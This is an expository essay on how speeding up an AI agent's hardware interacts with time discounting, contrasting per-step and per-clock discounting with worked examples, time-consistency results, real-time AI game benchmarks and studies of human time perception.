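# Relative speed and time discounting: how running the same agent faster changes its best strategy

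## What it means to run the same agent faster

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that serve some aim. When the agent is a computer program, its owner can move it to faster hardware without changing its code or its aim. It then does the same computations in less time, so its surroundings change less between its decisions. Its relative speed is how fast it computes compared with how fast its surroundings, or other agents, change. Several fields bear on whether a change in relative speed alters what the agent should do. Economists have theories of how to weigh later rewards, computer scientists have theories of acting under time limits, and writers on the future of AI have speculated since at least the 1990s about minds that think like humans but much faster.

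### One agent at two speeds

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, use an automated mail sorter to study programs that have to act in time. The machine scans the address on each letter and must route the letter to a bin, or reject it, before the next one arrives; otherwise the feed jams. Suppose a letter comes every four seconds and the owner replaces the processor with one twice as fast. The code, the letters, the bins and the goal of accurate sorting stay the same, and reading a given address takes as many operations as before. But more operations now fit between two letters, and each decision comes sooner after the scan.

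A *step* is one cycle in which the agent takes in information, computes and can choose an action. *Wall-clock time* is time measured by an ordinary clock in the outside world, while *subjective time* is measured by the agent's own steps. The *speed-up factor*, k, is how many times more steps the agent completes per second than before. If the old sorter took 100 steps a second and the new one takes 200, then k is 2, and each wall-clock second contains two subjective seconds.

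"Subjective" here does not imply that the sorter experiences anything. Even for minds that might have experiences, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes subjective time from a person's impression of how fast time is passing. For example, a stimulant drug can make an hour seem long while the brain's basic computations run at about the same speed.

The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from trial and reward. A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens at a step, say 1 for a letter in the right bin and 0 for anything else. Since rewards arrive at different times, the usual objective shrinks each one by a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma) and usually a little below 1, once for every step of delay, and then adds them up:

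total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 now. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total. (The exponent can count the agent's own steps or the ticks of an outside clock, and the two come apart as soon as the agent speeds up.)

Speed does not appear in the textbook version of this problem, because the environment waits for the agent to act. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that advances by one frame at fixed intervals whatever the agent is doing. If no decision has arrived, the environment applies a fallback action, typically to do nothing. The formula for the total stays the same, but the agent is now a procedure that takes time to run, rather than just a function from situations to actions. k matters because it sets how much of that procedure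 fits into a frame.

The conversions are hard to keep track of when k is large, so the table below lists them. It assumes that a message takes 0.2 seconds to travel between distant points on the internet and back.

| | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second becomes | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
| One day becomes | 10 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| A network round trip becomes | 2 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 2.3 days |
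| In one subjective second light travels | 30,000 km | 300 km | 300 m |

Bostrom gave the best-known description of such a world in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*. A human mind runs on a computer at ten thousand times its natural speed, and a biological friend drops a teacup. The fast mind watches the cup fall towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. The example illustrates the right kind of effect but somewhat exaggerates its size. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which is 75 subjective minutes at that speed. A fall lasting several subjective hours would need a drop of more than five metres.

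The last row of the table shows a million-fold speed-up. Light then covers 300 metres in a subjective second, which is its ordinary speed divided by k. That is roughly the speed of an airliner, so a question sent to another continent would seem to take about as long as a flight there. Both this example and the previous one are thought experiments, because nobody has run a mind at these speeds.

### What "the same agent" can hold fixed

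"The same agent, only faster" can mean an agent with the same policy, the same objective, or the same learning rule. Whether speed changes its behaviour depends on which of these people mean, and I suspect that a good deal of disagreement comes from their not specifying.

With a fixed policy, the program gives the same outputs for the same inputs at every speed. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, isolated this case in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*. They used a short script that reads the enemies' coordinates and decides where to turn and when to fire, and ran it with and without a pause before every action. During the pause, the script waited for an answer from another program's server and then discarded it, so the rule for choosing actions stayed the same. On a Windows computer, the pause lowered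 the script's shooting accuracy by between 6.5 and 8.7 percentage points. On a Linux computer, it caused no measurable loss. Missed ticks seem to explain the difference. The game advances 35 times a second, and when a tick passes without a fresh decision, the game repeats the last action. The Linux machine missed fewer than one tick in a thousand. Speed affected this fixed policy only where it changed which moments of the game the script could act on.

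A fixed policy can therefore behave differently because its inputs differ. One reason is that observations can be out of date by the time the agent acts on them. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the time from an observation to when the resulting action takes effect the "action age". In one of the paper's games of *Snake*, a model chose to turn left, which was safe in the position it observed, but its answer took 824 milliseconds and the game advanced every 667. The snake had already moved down a square, and the turn took it into a fatal obstacle. If the same computation had taken half as long, 412 milliseconds, the same answer could have arrived before the game advanced.

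The other reason is that some programs read a clock. A chess program instructed to search for two seconds and then move examines about k times as many positions after a speed-up, and may well choose a different move. Pan and colleagues had to account for this in their design because running their games faster also changed the time information they showed the models.

Russell and Subramanian write Agent(*l*, *M*) for the map that results from running program *l* on machine *M*, which takes everything perceived so far to the action at that instant. They write *kM* for a machine k times as fast. Agent(*l*, *M*) and Agent(*l*, *kM*) use the same program, but the two maps can differ because at any given instant the faster machine may have finished a computation that the slower one is still running. An observer who sees only the actions and their wall-clock times might take them for two different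 agents.

Holding the objective fixed instead means that the designer (or the agent itself, if it can revise its own policy) works out again which policy scores best at the new speed. Suppose the mail sorter has three procedures for reading an address, with the qualities and running times from a small example by Russell and Subramanian: 0.2 in two seconds, 0.5 in five seconds and 0.7 in seven seconds. They prove that, with a known deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If a letter arrives every four seconds, only the first procedure fits, and the sorter scores 0.2 per letter. Doubling the speed cuts the running times to 1, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds, so all three fit and the best program runs the third, for a score of 0.7. A sorter that kept running the first procedure would still score 0.2 and would be idle for the rest of each interval.

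The same learning rule can produce different policies at different speeds. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes training language models on games such as *Frogger* that advance after the model has produced a set number of tokens, the word fragments that make up its output. If the model is still reasoning, the game cuts it off and the training data record an empty action, which never happens in a game that waits for its player. The token allowance corresponds to k, since a model that writes twice as fast gets twice as many tokens per move. The training also raises the time pressure gradually so that the model can adapt strategies learned under mild pressure to harsher conditions. There would be little reason to do this if one policy worked equally well at every speed. So training an agent at high speed probably produces a different agent from training it slowly and speeding it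 up afterwards.

Claims about a fast agent's *best* strategy hold its objective fixed and let its policy vary. Predicting what a finished program will do on a new machine requires holding its policy fixed, so an answer to one question can be badly wrong for the other.

### A faster agent or a slower world

Speeding an agent up by a factor k is the same as slowing everything else down by k. The proof is a change of units. Let the agent take one step every δ seconds, and let the state of the world, x, change at a rate that depends on that state and on the agent's current action, a:

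dx/dt = f(x, a)

After the speed-up the agent takes a step every δ/k seconds. Now measure time in subjective seconds, τ = kt. In these units the steps are δ apart again, as they were at the start, and the world obeys

dx/dτ = f(x, a)/k

Running an agent k times faster is equivalent to running the original agent in a world where everything happens k times more slowly. The observations, the actions and their order are the same. The total reward is also the same, provided that the discounting is converted to the new time units along with everything else. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, begins from the limiting case: "If everything speeded up equally, there would be no change."

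The equivalence is useful because slowing a game is much easier than making a large model think faster. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, built 100 small visual games whose clocks they could slow or stop. At the highest difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of them at natural speed, 57% when the games ran 64 times more slowly, and 75% when the games froze until it acted. Pausing is the limit as k grows without bound, so the remaining 25% are failures that more speed would not fix. Pan and colleagues found that pausing can change which of two models scores higher. GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds to answer, beat a half-second decision model called Jev in five of six types of game when the games paused for them. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

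If only the processor gets faster, "everything else" includes the agent's own camera, limbs, network cable and electricity supply. Aggarwal and Welleck slowed every clock inside the game but still delivered mouse clicks and screenshots in real time, with a typical delay under 50 milliseconds. In a game slowed 64 times, that delay takes up less than one millisecond of game time. A model with a processor 64 times as fast and the old connection would still lose the full delay. The 57% therefore strictly applies to an agent whose processor and connection to the game have sped up together. The difference hardly matters for a model that often needs more than ten seconds per action, but at k = 1,000,000 the delay would make up most of the time per action.

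If the sensors and body count as part of the agent, the equivalence is exact only when they speed up too, and some are hard to speed up. A camera that takes k times as many pictures per second catches 1/k of the light in each, so, as Sandberg notes, the world looks dim and noisy to a fast sensor. Bandwidth per subjective second also falls. At a million-fold speed-up, a line that carries a gigabit per second delivers only a kilobit per subjective second. Engineers can add bandwidth, but signal delay is already close to the limit set by the speed of light, so they can do little to reduce it except move things closer together.

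Bodies respond slowly, and Sandberg adds that for many physical systems the response time grows in proportion to size. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) argues that a faster mind therefore suits a proportionally smaller body. He uses "ems" to mean emulations of particular human brains on computers. An em at a thousand times human speed would have a body about a millimetre tall, and gravity would seem weaker to it and the wind stronger. To meet others in virtual reality without a noticeable lag, it would have to stay within 15 kilometres of them. Light makes the 30-kilometre round trip in a tenth of a millisecond, which would feel to such an em like a tenth of a second, about the limit of human reactions. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, Bostrom also describes fast minds coping by being very tiny or by living in virtual surroundings.

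Hanson expects the cost of running an em, including energy, to be roughly proportional to its speed, probably from at least a million times slower than the human rate to at least a million times faster. A subjective hour then costs about the same at any speed, but an agent running k times faster has to pay for k times as many subjective hours from the same daily income. In the slowed-world description, its income arrives k times more slowly, along with everything else.

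Sometimes speed makes no difference. In untimed chess the board does not change while a player thinks, so f is zero between moves, and f divided by k is zero too. A program that examines a fixed number of positions per move plays the same game on a laptop as on a supercomputer. *Faynt* (2026), which describes programs that play the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, gives a recent example. In its benchmark matches the game advances only after both players have responded, so the results do not depend on how fast either one computes. Speed does matter in live play, which runs at 60 frames a second and leaves under 17 milliseconds for each decision. It also matters in tournament chess, which is timed. Russell and Subramanian point out that a program which searches every line to the end, and so always finds the best move, would lose on time. Even without a chess clock, speed makes no difference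 only if the program's limit counts positions rather than seconds, the agent has no other use for the time it saves, and a win today is worth no more to it than a win next year.

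## Discounting by steps and discounting by the clock

If an agent prefers a win today to a win next year, running it faster can change how much it values the later win, depending on how it measures delay. If its code multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ < 1 for every step of delay, a faster processor fits more steps into the year, so next year's win counts for less. If its code discounts by calendar time, next year's win has the same weight at every speed.

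Suppose the agent completes n steps per second before the speed-up. Afterwards a delay of T seconds contains nkT steps, so *step discounting* multiplies a reward R by γ to the power nkT. Economists usually write the same thing with a continuous discount rate, r, which here equals −n ln γ. In that notation, with exp(x) for e to the power x, a step discounter values the reward at

R·exp(−rkT)

*Clock discounting* depends only on the delay in the outside world, so a clock discounter values it at

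R·exp(−rT)

The two agree when k is 1. (An agent that counts steps can still discount by the clock if it replaces γ with γ to the power 1/k after the speed-up.)

Suppose the agent chooses between a reward A at time S and a larger reward B at a later time T. The clock discounter prefers B if ln(B/A) is greater than r(T − S). Since k does not appear in this condition, the clock discounter ranks any list of dated rewards in the same order at every speed. The step discounter prefers B only if ln(B/A) is greater than rk(T − S). The right-hand side grows with k, so for every such pair there is a speed above which the step discounter takes the smaller, earlier reward.

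Both formulas assume that outside events determine when the reward arrives. But some rewards arrive when the agent finishes a computation, such as a proof that takes a fixed number of steps. Running the agent k times faster then shortens the delay from T seconds to T/k. The step discounter values the reward at R·exp(−rT) at every speed, while the clock discounter values it at R·exp(−rT/k), which rises with k. A speed-up therefore makes a step discounter less patient about outside events but doesn't change its patience about its own work. A clock discounter stays as patient about outside events and becomes more willing to start long computations, since they finish sooner.

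### 100 now or 150 in a day

Suppose an agent can have 100 now or 150 in a day, and its discount rate is 0.1 per subjective day. It has nothing useful to do and would learn nothing while it waits. At its original speed, the 150 is worth 150·exp(−0.1), or 135.7, so it waits. At ten times that speed, the day contains ten subjective days. A step discounter values the 150 at 150·exp(−1), or 55.2, and takes the 100.

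| Speed-up factor k | Value now of 150 in a day, step discounter | Value now of 150 in a day, clock discounter | Smallest reward in a day that a step discounter would wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135.7 | 135.7 | 110.5 |
| 2 | 122.8 | 135.7 | 122.1 |
| 4 | 100.5 | 135.7 | 149.2 |
| 5 | 91.0 | 135.7 | 164.9 |
| 10 | 55.2 | 135.7 | 271.8 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 135.7 | 2.2 million |

The choice flips where 150·exp(−0.1k) = 100, at k = ln(1.5)/0.1 ≈ 4.05. This calculation does not show whether the agent's preferences have changed at that point or only its circumstances.

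A rate of 0.1 per day is very steep by human standards. A lower rate only raises the speed-up at which the flip happens, to about 2,960 for a rate of 5% per subjective year. At a million-fold speed-up, this lower rate halves the value of a reward for every seven minutes of wall-clock delay.

The flip in the table applies only to a step discounter that has to keep running while it waits. If the agent can pause its own processor, it takes no steps during the pause, so a reward that arrives at the end keeps its full value, and the agent prefers 150 in a day to 100 now at any k. Such an agent has a reason to run slowly, or to stop, whenever it is waiting for the outside world. It would even accept a pause of a thousand years to turn 100 into 101, provided that nothing could go wrong in the meantime.

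### Plans that a speed-up overturns

Suppose the agent receives the same offer at noon on Monday, at its original speed, and the 100 remains available throughout. It decides to wait for the 150, due at noon on Tuesday. At midnight its owner moves it to hardware ten times as fast, so the remaining twelve hours now contain five subjective days. Because the agent discounts by steps, it now values the 150 at only 91.0 and takes the 100. On the old hardware, it would have valued the 150 at 142.7 at midnight. If the owner had moved it less than 9.7 hours before the payment, it would still have waited for the 150.

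In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a general test for this kind of inconsistency. They allow an agent to use different discount weights at different ages, and prove that its plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if its later weights are its original weights multiplied by a constant. The agent in the example fails this test. Before the move, it weights a reward on Wednesday at 0.905 times the same reward on Tuesday. After the move, the ratio is 0.368, so no constant multiple turns one set of weights into the other. A clock discounter passes because its ratio stays at 0.905.

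A step discounter that foresees the speed-up passes too. On Monday it would count half a subjective day of steps before midnight and five days of steps afterwards. That makes the 150 worth 86.5, so it takes the 100 at once and never makes the plan. It is impatient but consistent. An agent makes the plan and then drops it only if it did not know about the speed-up or failed to allow for it. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent whose weights drift only slightly loses little by its original standard, so small fluctuations in processor speed should do little harm.

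So far the discounting has been exponential, so each further unit of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. *Hyperbolic* discounting uses weights such as 1/(1 + ct), where t is the delay and c sets how steep the curve is. The weight falls fast at first and slowly later, so an agent can reverse its plans even if its speed doesn't change. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give an example with t in days and c equal to 1. On Monday the agent considers a choice it will face on Tuesday, between a reward of 16 that day and one of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the 16 is worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10, so the agent intends to wait. On Tuesday the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 15, so it takes the 16.

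If this agent measures delay in subjective days, its speed k determines whether the reversal happens. On Monday it compares 16/(1 + k) with 30/(1 + 2k) and prefers to wait if k is below 7. On Tuesday it compares 16 with 30/(1 + k) and prefers to wait only if k is below 0.875. The reversal therefore occurs at speeds between 0.875 and 7. An agent running ten times faster prefers the 16 on both days, so here the speed-up removes the inconsistency by making the agent impatient from the start.

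Running an agent faster can also make its preference reverse as a reward approaches. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes a stranger who offers a choice of $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366. At its original speed, an agent with c equal to 0.01 per subjective day prefers the $1.1 million from the start. It still does on day 365, because waiting one more day reduces the larger sum's value only to $1.09 million. At twenty times that speed, the agent also prefers the larger sum a year ahead, because 366 days is proportionally only slightly longer than 365 at any speed. But on day 365 the remaining wait is twenty subjective days, which reduces the larger sum's value to $0.92 million, so the agent takes the $1 million. An exponential step discounter fast enough to take the $1 million on day 365 would have planned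 to do so from the start.

This kind of inconsistency can reduce the reward an agent receives. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about rewards in the current step and the next one. It can collect a payoff at any step, and the payoff rises each time it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 and so on. At every step it prefers to collect at the next, so it never does, and its total reward is zero. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) demonstrated procrastination in a simulated agent with hyperbolic discounting.

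Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an advanced AI might repair such preferences by replacing the weight 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the change. Its later selves would then weigh rewards as it did on the day of the change. If the agent in their example does this on Monday, then on Tuesday it compares 16/2 with 30/3 and waits, as planned. The repair fails when the agent speeds up if it measures time in its own steps. Suppose it starts running ten times faster on Tuesday morning. Wednesday is now ten subjective days away, so the 30 is worth only 30/12, or 2.5, while the 16 is still worth 8, and the agent takes the 16. Measuring t and m by an outside clock avoids the problem.

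Miller and Yampolskiy point out that even an outside clock may not be available to every agent. Under the theory of relativity, a copy of the agent that travels to another solar system and back at high speed ages less than the copy that stays home. If elapsed time affects their preferences, the two may want different trade-offs when they meet. Two copies that discount by steps can also come to want different trade-offs without either one travelling, if one has a faster processor.

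### Why an agent discounts, and which clock that implies

Which clock an agent should use depends on why it discounts. One reason is that it may be cut off before it receives a reward. If the agent runs a constant risk λ per unit of time of being cut off, its chance of surviving for a time t is exp(−λt). *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that this is the only survival curve without memory, meaning that the chance of lasting another hour is the same however long the agent has already lasted. Fedus and colleagues multiply each reward by the chance of surviving to receive it, which gives ordinary exponential discounting with γ equal to exp(−λ).

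The yearly rate of power cuts and of owners switching machines off doesn't depend on processor speed, so risks of this kind support clock discounting. This is hard to see in the textbook versions because they state the risk per step. Lattimore and Hutter, for example, describe an agent that dies with probability 1 − γ at each step. Stating the risk per step makes no difference if the agent always runs at one speed. But an agent that keeps the same γ after a k-fold speed-up acts as though the speed-up had made power cuts k times as frequent.

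An agent may also be unsure how large the risk is. If its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean c, its expected chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + ct), which is the hyperbolic weight. Fedus and colleagues take this result from Sozou and use it to argue that hyperbolic preferences need not be irrational. The agent need not drop its plans, because surviving for a time m is evidence that the risk is low, and by Bayes' rule its chance of surviving a further t becomes (1 + cm)/(1 + cm + ct). When c is 1, this is Miller and Yampolskiy's repaired weight multiplied by a constant, so it passes Lattimore and Hutter's test. Reversals occur when the agent applies the original curve afresh each day and ignores the evidence from its own survival.

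Another reason to discount is that the agent may make a mistake. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined results from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR had timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and recorded how often AI agents completed them. Success rates fell as tasks got longer, roughly as if an agent ran a constant risk of failing for each minute a person would need. An agent that completes half of the one-hour tasks should then complete a quarter of the two-hour tasks. Each agent therefore has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, it was 59 minutes. At a constant risk, this model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

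Ord measures the half-life by how long the task takes a human, not how long it takes the agent. If an agent runs twice as fast, its odds of success on a given task should stay the same, but it has twice as many chances to fail each second. A risk of error per step therefore supports step discounting only when the agent has to keep working until the reward arrives, such as when it must run a factory without a serious mistake until the end of the day. If the reward is a bank deposit that matures tomorrow, the agent can stop working and make no mistakes.

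The risk per step may not be constant either. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on, but shows that success curves like METR's cannot establish this. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be the safer ones, so the combined curve will look as though risk declines even when the risk within each task is constant.

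Running each task more than once can also show whether tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent completes half the tasks of a certain length and they are all equally hard, two runs of the same task should both succeed a quarter of the time. If half the tasks are certain successes and the rest are certain failures, both runs should succeed half the time. Zhao applied this to METR's repeated runs, under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. For five frontier models in an earlier release of the data, the results were evidence against an average risk that is constant or declining. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. So it seems too early to say what shape of step discounting this reason supports, and the exponential formula may only be an approximation.

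Interest is a third reason to discount, at least for money. Miller and Yampolskiy show that an agent that can borrow and lend at rate i is indifferent between an amount X now and X(1 + i)ᵗ after t periods. Banks count those periods by the calendar, so this reason also implies discounting by the clock.

Access to credit removes the flip in the 100-or-150 example. At 5% a year, an agent that is owed 150 tomorrow can borrow about 149.98 against it today. A step discounter at k = 10 should choose the 150, borrow against it and spend the loan at once. Its impatience still affects when it spends, but no longer which payment it takes. If a large share of borrowers were fast step discounters, their demand for loans might push up the market rate. Many rewards, such as seeing a particular event happen, cannot be borrowed in this way.

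Finally, an agent may simply prefer earlier rewards. The designer then has to choose which clock to use, because no fact about the world determines the right one, and rationality does not seem to either. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that economists' definition of rationality does not even require exponential discounting, and they quote Paul Samuelson, who proposed the standard formula in 1937, on the "arbitrariness" of its assumptions. A programmer who sets γ to 0.99 per step has chosen step discounting, probably without thinking about what should happen on a faster machine.

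An agent may discount for several reasons at once. If λ is the part of its discount rate that runs by the clock and ρ is the part that runs by its own steps, a reward after time T is worth

R·exp(−(λ + ρk)T)

At k = 1 only the sum of λ and ρ matters. Suppose they total 0.1 per day, as in the example, so that 150 in a day is worth 135.7. If the whole rate runs by steps, the agent switches to the 100 at a speed-up of 4.05. If half of it runs by steps, the agent switches at 7.1, and if a tenth does, at 31.5. If none of it does, the agent never switches. All four agents make the same choices between dated rewards at their original speed, so observing them at that speed would not show which ones will switch on faster hardware.

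In the limiting case, λ and ρ are both zero, so the agent does not discount and waits for the 150 at every speed. Lattimore and Hutter include this case and mention its usual difficulty: an agent that may live forever can face infinite total rewards. They avoid this by admitting only environments in which expected rewards eventually dwindle. They also cite the view that an explicit discount is unnecessary because the description of the environment can already include the risks of delay. An undiscounted agent that might lose power tonight still has a reason to prefer 100 now to 101 tomorrow. It treats that risk as a probability and measures it on whichever clock the risk follows, so a change of speed does not mislead it.

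### The dispute over the natural discount rate

In *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, a 2011 essay on the forum LessWrong, Cannell argued that very fast minds would turn inwards and not settle other stars. Light takes 4.2 calendar years to reach the nearest star, or 4.2 million subjective years for a mind running a million times faster. Even for humans today, Cannell wrote, the opportunity cost of an interstellar expedition "vastly exceeds any realistic discounted returns", and every gain in speed would raise it in proportion.

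A ship travelling close to the speed of light takes just over four years to reach the nearest star. Discounted at 1% per calendar year, a reward on arrival keeps 96% of its value, but at 1% per subjective year its weight is exp(−42,000), which is effectively zero.

One commenter objected to the assumption that a mind that does a century's thinking in a day will care as little about tomorrow as people care about the next century. The commenter argued that the "natural" discount rate depends more on how long the machine expects to last and how far ahead it can predict the world better than by guessing. Cannell replied that he had not meant to tie the discount rate to subjective time. He tended to agree about lifetime and prediction, though he thought it difficult to show why the connection should always hold. He added that for a fast thinker the subjective rate of return falls just as much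 on investments in better computers as on investments in space, so this fall was not the core of his case against expansion.

Cannell was right to give up step discounting, since it would have undermined his own alternative, which was for fast minds to invest in better semiconductors. At a million-fold speed-up, a chip factory that takes two years to pay off takes two million subjective years, and discounting at 1% per subjective year makes its returns as worthless as those from the star. He imagined that minds sped up a billion-fold could bring out a new generation of hardware in eight hours, but even that would be a wait of nearly a million subjective years. An agent that discounts so steeply would invest in neither the factory nor the new hardware. His remaining claim, that computers are the better investment, has to rest on their actual returns.

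Expected lifetime does seem to support discounting by the clock in most cases. Another commenter suggested that living a million times longer would probably offset the impatience of thinking a million times faster. This is right if "longer" means in subjective years. Suppose a machine expects to last L calendar years at any speed, with a constant risk of 1/L per year. If it runs k times faster, its risk per subjective year is 1/(kL), and a delay of T calendar years contains kT subjective years. The product is T/L, which doesn't depend on k, so the machine discounts by the clock. This fails if the machine wears out with use and so lasts a fixed number of steps, because its lifetime in calendar years then shrinks by a factor of k.

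How far ahead the agent can predict is harder to assign to a clock, because it depends on the pace of whatever the agent is trying to predict. Weather and harvests become unpredictable over days and months, however fast the forecaster thinks, while a market full of other fast traders may become unpredictable within a second. That pace matches the agent's own steps only if the things it predicts have sped up along with it. Unpredictability also differs slightly from the other reasons for discounting. A distant reward keeps its value, but the agent can't tell which of its actions would bring the reward about, so the distant future doesn't help it choose between them.

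Other commenters challenged the conclusion by pointing out that an AI could wait as long as its goals required, and that a fast mind need not run at full speed all the time. Still others argued that the typical mind's patience hardly matters, because if even a few agents want to expand, they will be the ones who settle the stars. This last objection seems strong to the extent that nobody can stop those few, and it applies whether most fast minds discount by steps or by the clock.

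An earlier discussion of cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, also raised the choice of clock. A person frozen for a thousand years experiences no subjective time, so under step discounting the first day after revival should count about as much as tomorrow. One participant accepted this and concluded that people who discount by subjective time should freeze or slow themselves to make future rewards matter more. Another replied that discounting for unpredictability does not depend on how fast anyone is running, because the freezer, or the civilisation maintaining it, may fail in the meantime. Another suggestion was that people in fact discount by the calendar, which would explain why so few take an interest in a revived self.

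That discussion started from the opposite possibility, that fast hardware could offer an escape from discounting. Suppose a mind gains one unit of reward every subjective year, forever, and discounts at 1% a year. If it discounts by calendar time, its total is 100 times the speed-up factor, so running a thousand times faster raises the total from 100 to 100,000. If it discounts by its own steps, the total is 100 at every speed. Faster hardware therefore benefits only the clock discounter when rewards come with each moment of running.

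### Perceived time in human choices

People differ in how long a given delay feels, and there is some evidence that this affects their patience. Bradford, Dolan and Galizzi (2019), in *Looking ahead*, tested 178 participants in a London laboratory. Participants marked how far away six dates seemed, from tomorrow to a year ahead, on a line running from "very short" to "very long". They also made 108 choices between £100 sooner and a larger sum later, and each participant had a 5% chance of being paid according to one of those choices.

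When the researchers measured the delays by the calendar, the estimated discount rate fell from 111% a year for a one-day delay to 56% for a one-year delay, which is the usual hyperbolic pattern. When they used the marks on the line to convert the delays into perceived days, the rates were much lower, falling from 23% to 12%, and the rates for delays of a week or more were statistically indistinguishable.

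A short calculation shows how perception could produce the pattern. Suppose that a delay t feels as long as ln(1 + at)/a, where a larger value of a means that distant periods seem more compressed. A person who discounts each unit of felt time at a constant rate b gives the reward a weight of

exp(−b·ln(1 + at)/a) = (1 + at)^(−b/a)

The discount curve is hyperbolic in calendar time, although the person discounts exponentially in felt time. Bradford and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was university students and that estimating attitudes to risk and time together, which they did not do, might by itself have removed some of the hyperbolic pattern.

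Lemoine (2015), in *Age-Induced Acceleration of Time*, studies discounting when time seems to pass faster as people grow older. In one of his psychological models, the felt length of a year is inversely proportional to age, so a year feels half as long at 40 as at 20. He proves that someone who discounts by felt time then becomes more patient by the calendar with age. This is the reverse of speeding up a step discounter, because each calendar year contains less of the time the person counts. Lemoine cites several studies in which older people were more patient, and one that found the opposite.

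Lemoine also separates people who foresee the change from people who assume that time will always pass as it does now. Those who fully foresee it make consistent plans if and only if they discount exponentially, which agrees with the result for a step discounter that knows about its speed-up. Those who do not foresee it can be consistent only if they discount hyperbolically or not at all. For example, suppose a person of age s gives a reward at age t the weight s/t. At 20, a reward at 40 has weight 0.5 and a reward at 50 has weight 0.4. At 30, the weights are 0.75 and 0.6. The ratio between the two weights is the same at both ages, so the person keeps to the plan. A hyperbolic discounter becomes more impatient as a reward gets closer, but here the person also becomes more patient with age, and the two effects cancel exactly.

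These findings concern how long a delay seems, not how much processing takes place during it, a distinction that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's stimulant example illustrates. Participants in the London experiment compressed long delays more than short ones, so their perception could turn an exponential discount curve into a hyperbolic one, whereas a speed-up multiplies every delay by the same k, so an exponential step discounter becomes a steeper exponential discounter and never a hyperbolic one. Bradford and colleagues did not change how fast anyone's brain worked, so their results leave open whether a person running ten times faster would discount by the calendar or by subjective time.

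## When to wait and when to act at once

The agent that chose between 100 now and 150 in a day had no other work and no electricity bill, so discounting was its only reason to take the 100. An agent with other work to do also loses what it could have earned during the wait, and somebody has to pay to keep it running.

### Three costs of waiting

Suppose the agent waits a time T for a reward R with its processor on and nothing useful to do. Let w be what it could earn per unit of subjective time at other work, after paying for its own computation, and let c be the cost of that computation. As before, λ is the part of its discount rate that runs by the clock and ρ the part that runs by its own steps. Waiting is then worth roughly

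R·exp(−(λ + ρk)T) − (w + c)kT

Running the agent k times faster multiplies ρ, w and c by k but leaves λ unchanged. The term wkT is the value forgone by waiting, and ckT is the running cost, which grows with k because a faster processor costs more per second.

The agent may be able to avoid some of these costs by pausing, or by doing other work until the reward arrives.

| Cost | Agent stays on and idle | Agent pauses | Agent does other work meanwhile |
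|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting by the clock | Same at every k | Same at every k | Same at every k |
| Discounting by steps | Grows with k | None | Grows with k |
| Opportunity cost | Grows with k | Grows with k | None |
| Running cost | Grows with k | Storage only | Covered by the other work |

So an agent with nothing else to do should pause, and a clock discounter with plenty to do should work. The entry for the opportunity cost of pausing doesn't apply to a pure step discounter whose other work will still be there after the pause. That agent loses nothing by its own discounting, because it does the same work at the same steps as before.

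A paused mind still takes up memory. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that an emulated brain needs the same amount of memory at any speed, so slowing it down cuts only its computing costs and saves little once memory becomes the main expense. From Grace's figures for the brain, Hanson estimated that the two costs are equal somewhere between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. On the middle estimate, storing a mind for a month costs as much as running it at human speed for a quarter of a millisecond. Even on the highest estimate, a month of storage costs less than three seconds of running at human speed.

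These savings assume that the agent rents its hardware and can stop paying. Hanson expects ems to spend about as much on hardware rental as on energy and cooling, so an agent that owns its machine and leaves it idle would save only about half as much.

### Waiting for information

Suppose an agent can start an irreversible project that is equally likely to yield 40 or −20, for an average of 10. If it waits a month, it will learn which yield to expect and start the project only if it is 40, which raises the average to 20. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. Here it is 10, before subtracting any loss from the delay.

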